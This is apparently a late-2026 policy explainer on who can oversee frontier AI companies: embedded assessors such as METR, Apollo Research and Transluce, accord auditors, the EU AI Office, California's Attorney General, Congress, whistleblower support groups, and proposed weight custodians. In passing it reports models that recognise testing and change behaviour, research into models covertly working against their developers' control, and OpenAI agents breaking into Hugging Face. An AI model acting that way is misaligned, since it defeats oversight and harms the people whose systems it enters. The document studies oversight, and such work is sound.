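Some companies now give private evaluators extensive inside access, but only under agreements the companies accept voluntarily. Public authorities can force a company to answer questions, but few have staff working inside one.

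| Body | Status | What it may see | Whom it answers to | What it may publish | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded assessor | Exists | What the company agrees to show | Its own board, and the company under their contract | Its findings, minus the company's redactions | Nothing |
| Auditor under the White House accord | Due by 31 December 2026 | Not yet public | Probably the company that hires it | Not yet public | Nothing, as far as is known |
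| EU AI Office | Exists | Tips, company documents, the model and its source code | The European Commission | Findings, within confidentiality rules | Information, access and corrective measures |
| California's Attorney General | Exists | Staff reports and any records the office demands | Voters | Court filings and, from 2027, yearly anonymised summaries | Documents, testimony and, through a court, penalties |
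| Congressional committee | Exists | What people bring it and what it subpoenas | Voters | Almost anything its members choose | Documents and testimony |
| Support group or lawyer | Exists | What the insider shows them | The insider, if she is their client | What she permits | Nothing |
| AI whistleblower office | Proposed | Reports from insiders | A government | Whatever its law allows | Whatever its law allows |
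| Inspector who interviews AI staff | Proposed | Staff in private, and records | A government | Whatever the law allows | Access and interviews |
| Custodian of weights | Proposed | A locked copy of the model | The parties to the agreement | Nothing about the contents | Nothing |

### From finished models to a desk in the office

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why such tests miss too much. A model can do damage inside the company long before its release. Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use. And a model may recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour.

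The old terms also restricted what evaluators could disclose. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that assessors signed non-disclosure agreements and that the company reviewed and approved their publications. Its contract excerpts treated the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the contract as confidential. An assessor who found something alarming in such a model needed OpenAI's written consent to tell the public, though one excerpt allowed disclosures required by law or court order.

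Outside evaluators gained more access to AI companies' models in 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators continuing "employee-like access" in September, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. People who work under such an arrangement are called embedded assessors.

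### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first arrangement on 15 October and compared it to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks. Six METR staff have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic wants evaluators who neither own its shares nor depend on it. Accenture is an awkward fit for these criteria because it sells services built on Anthropic's models.

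Anthropic gave up any veto over what METR publishes. It can still require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. A METR review published five days later, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was still subject to older terms that let Anthropic veto the entire review, although the company redacted nothing.

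The first large test came in November, with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help competitors. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public from this assessment, which began before the October announcement.

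Readers therefore got the conclusion but had to trust METR for most of the reasons. METR reduced this problem by listing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also disagreed publicly with Anthropic, which a deferential assessor would probably have avoided. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

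### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November. It covers four organisations, each with a separate scope. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with the two sets of OpenAI terms that the assessors have described most fully.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people, continuing | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
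| Question | How risky are the models and the company's practices? | Do models covertly work against their developers' control? | How good are OpenAI's own alignment tests? |
| Access | Much the same tools as the company's risk staff | Selected models, training records and monitoring data | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
| Staff | Anthropic encourages them to share information | Free discussion only with people OpenAI has approved | No published term |
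| What the company can remove | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the nonprofit's access as "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether they can see more, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The nonprofit takes no payment beyond computing costs, equipment and a workspace.

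The rule about internal-only models matters most to a worried insider, because the public cannot examine those models. Transluce is allowed to test at least one but not to publish the results. It will send its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Disputes about access or redactions can also reach the committee. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a campaign page, notes that nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The committee is therefore not an outside body, though it is useful for it to see the findings.

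METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, and can set its own priorities there. Goodfire, which analyses what happens inside a model's network, will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this makes Goodfire's role look a lot like contract work. He considers all four good choices but thinks the programme falls short of what Altman promised.

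OpenAI can also ask an assessor to wait before publishing. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes the company's September principles, which included a period for fixing what assessors find. That is reasonable for a security hole, since attackers could read the report before the hole is fixed. But if the finding is that managers ignored a failed test, a delay helps only the managers, because there is nothing to patch.

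Apollo Research explains in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that it secured the right to describe publicly the conditions it works under and what those conditions kept it from finding out.

### Whether staff may speak to them

At Anthropic, staff may talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risk. OpenAI is much more restrictive. If an unapproved OpenAI employee approaches Apollo's team, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to staff at all, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects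 to deepen the relationships.

Apollo also cannot publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. This rule has some justification, because an assessor that published rumours would soon publish something false. The duty to involve the company is harder to defend. An employee who raised a secret worry would in effect be reporting it to her employer, and the dismissals over contacts with METR would give her good reason to stay silent.

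The assessors' scopes are a bigger obstacle for the engineer. Apollo is looking for models that disobey their developers, so a model that obediently helped a corrupt chief executive break into someone's email would pass. METR has a wider brief at Anthropic and might notice such a project in the internal systems, but no published scope includes watching the executives. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings when making decisions.

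### The accord's auditors

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, includes a promise to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they have standards to measure against.

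Embedded assessors might count towards the promise, and OpenAI presents its November agreements as part of keeping it. An auditor in the ordinary sense instead checks whether a company followed its own rules. That could help an insider who reports that managers skipped a required review, but not one who thinks the rules are too weak. It is also unclear whether the auditors will hear from staff directly.

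### Public authorities

The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees the most powerful general-purpose models, opened an online tool in November 2025 for reporting suspected breaches of the AI Act. An insider can write in any official EU language, stay anonymous, and use an encrypted inbox to answer questions and follow progress. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself or through experts it appoints, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. It can fine a company that refuses. No other recipient described here has both a staffed inbox for AI concerns and the power to inspect a model.

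In California, the Attorney General receives reports from the safety staff whom SB 53 covers, can demand records, and can ask a court for penalties of up to $1 million for each breach of the law's transparency rules. The state's Office of Emergency Services takes reports of critical safety incidents from companies and the public, and receives large developers' confidential summaries of the risks they see in using models internally. It can compare a tip with what the company has told the state, but as an emergency agency it is not set up to test models.

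OpenAI tells its staff that they may go to government agencies and names four: the National Labor Relations Board, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the Securities and Exchange Commission, and California's Attorney General. Only the Attorney General has a specific role in AI safety.

Congress can publish more freely than any of these. A committee can subpoena documents and witnesses, take testimony behind closed doors and release what it likes. An assessor whose contract allows disclosures required by law could comply with a subpoena. But a single member cannot issue one, the majority usually decides whether a committee does, and a company can fight one in court for months. Few members have staff who could judge a disputed test result, though they would not need such staff to judge a plain abuse such as the plan to read officials' email.

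### Support groups

An insider needs a lawyer who doesn't work for her employer before she picks a recipient. Whistleblower Aid, a nonprofit legal organisation, represented Frances Haugen when she took Meta's documents to the SEC and Congress. The Signals Network and the Government Accountability Project also help people find legal advice. A lawyer can approach an authority without naming the client, and can tell her which documents not to take.

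Some groups help people who aren't yet sure they have anything to report. AIWI passes insiders' questions to independent experts without asking for confidential details. Psst, a nonprofit for technology workers, keeps an encrypted store where people can leave information while they decide what to do. It also looks for others with related concerns, so people who each thought they were alone may learn that they saw parts of the same problem. AIWI also lobbies the companies. It sent OpenAI a critique of the company's 2024 whistleblowing policy, and OpenAI replied that it was already revising the policy.

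These groups can compel nobody, and most are small. They are still the safest first call, because a mistake made there stays private.

### Three proposals

The United States has no government office for AI whistleblowers. Beri and Baker's design for one includes specialists who could distinguish a planted research experiment from a real plot, which the existing recipients of concerns mostly lack. The EU's reporting tool comes closest to such an office, but it covers only breaches of EU law.

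A second proposal is to let inspectors interview AI staff in private, as American inspectors already do with workers at nuclear plants and in ordinary workplaces. The main advantage is that when an inspector interviews everyone on a team, a person who discloses a concern does not stand out.

Inspectors' chance of learning about a secret project from staff interviews depends on how many people they interview and who chooses them. Suppose 200 people work on training and five of them know of the project. Interviewing 15 people at random would include at least one of the five about 33% of the time, and interviewing 40 would do so about 68% of the time. If the company chose the interviewees, it could exclude all five. Someone who knows must also be willing to answer, so inspectors would need a rule against lying to them, and staff would need protection for telling the truth.

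The third idea is to have someone outside the company hold the weights. Businesses do something similar with software, leaving the source code with an agent who hands it to the customer if the supplier goes bankrupt. A custodian would keep an encrypted copy of the weights and decrypt it only under agreed conditions, such as a court order, and only for testing in a secure room. No leading developer is known to have agreed to this as a check on its own conduct.

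A single custodian could be bribed, so the parties might split the key among five people so that any three can open the copy. If each keyholder independently has a 10% chance of agreeing to an improper request, three or more would agree about 0.9% of the time, compared with 10% for a single custodian. If each has an 80% chance of being available and willing when the request is proper, the copy would open about 94% of the time. Keyholders who all answer to one government would not be independent, so the 0.9% figure would mean little.

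Giving an outside body a copy of the weights would stop a company from destroying or altering the evidence. It would not stop an executive from using the company's own copy, and it would create a second copy that could be stolen. A simpler option is to deposit only a fingerprint, a short code that is calculated from the model file and changes if anyone alters a single weight. An inspector could then check that the model being tested matches the fingerprint, but not that the company uses that model everywhere. A condition that triggered automatic publication of the weights in a crisis would carry the same dangers as any other release.

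### When the government is the suspect

A federal agency might instead ask the engineer's company to adapt its model to identify critics of the president for surveillance. Federal regulators answer to the president, and the White House set the timetable for the accord's auditors. If the project is classified, an assessor without clearance cannot see it, and the engineer could commit a crime by describing it to them.

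SB 53 also leaves out harm from the federal government's lawful activities, and the EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. That leaves Congress and the courts. Members of the intelligence committees can lawfully hear secrets, and the Constitution protects what members do in legislative proceedings. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers at a subcommittee hearing, and the Supreme Court later held that prosecutors could not question him about it. But if the president's party controls both chambers and its members are loyal to the president, the opposition can do little but make speeches. An insider in that position should see a lawyer experienced with classified material before talking to anyone else.

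### When the assessor needs the company

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no power that Anthropic cannot revoke, and its people are too close to those they assess. METR has disclosed strong social ties between some of its staff and AI companies' employees, and it works from a building that also hosts some of them. An accountant with such ties would often have to step aside.

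Funding is less of a problem. According to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), METR takes no donations from AI companies or their staff and is funded by individuals, charities and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. But it depends on Anthropic for the access it needs to do this work.

The November reports are some evidence against Gyges, since METR published a disagreement and told readers how much Anthropic had cut. But neither report contained a finding that would have stopped a launch, so nobody yet knows how either side would respond to one. The company could end a six-week pilot by letting it run out, which is easier than an expulsion that would be public and embarrassing.

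A law could guarantee access and let someone other than the company choose the assessor, but expertise would still be scarce. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, stressed that evaluators' skill and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Until such a law exists, the engineer should treat an embedded assessor as a possible witness and take the executive's messages to someone with subpoena power.
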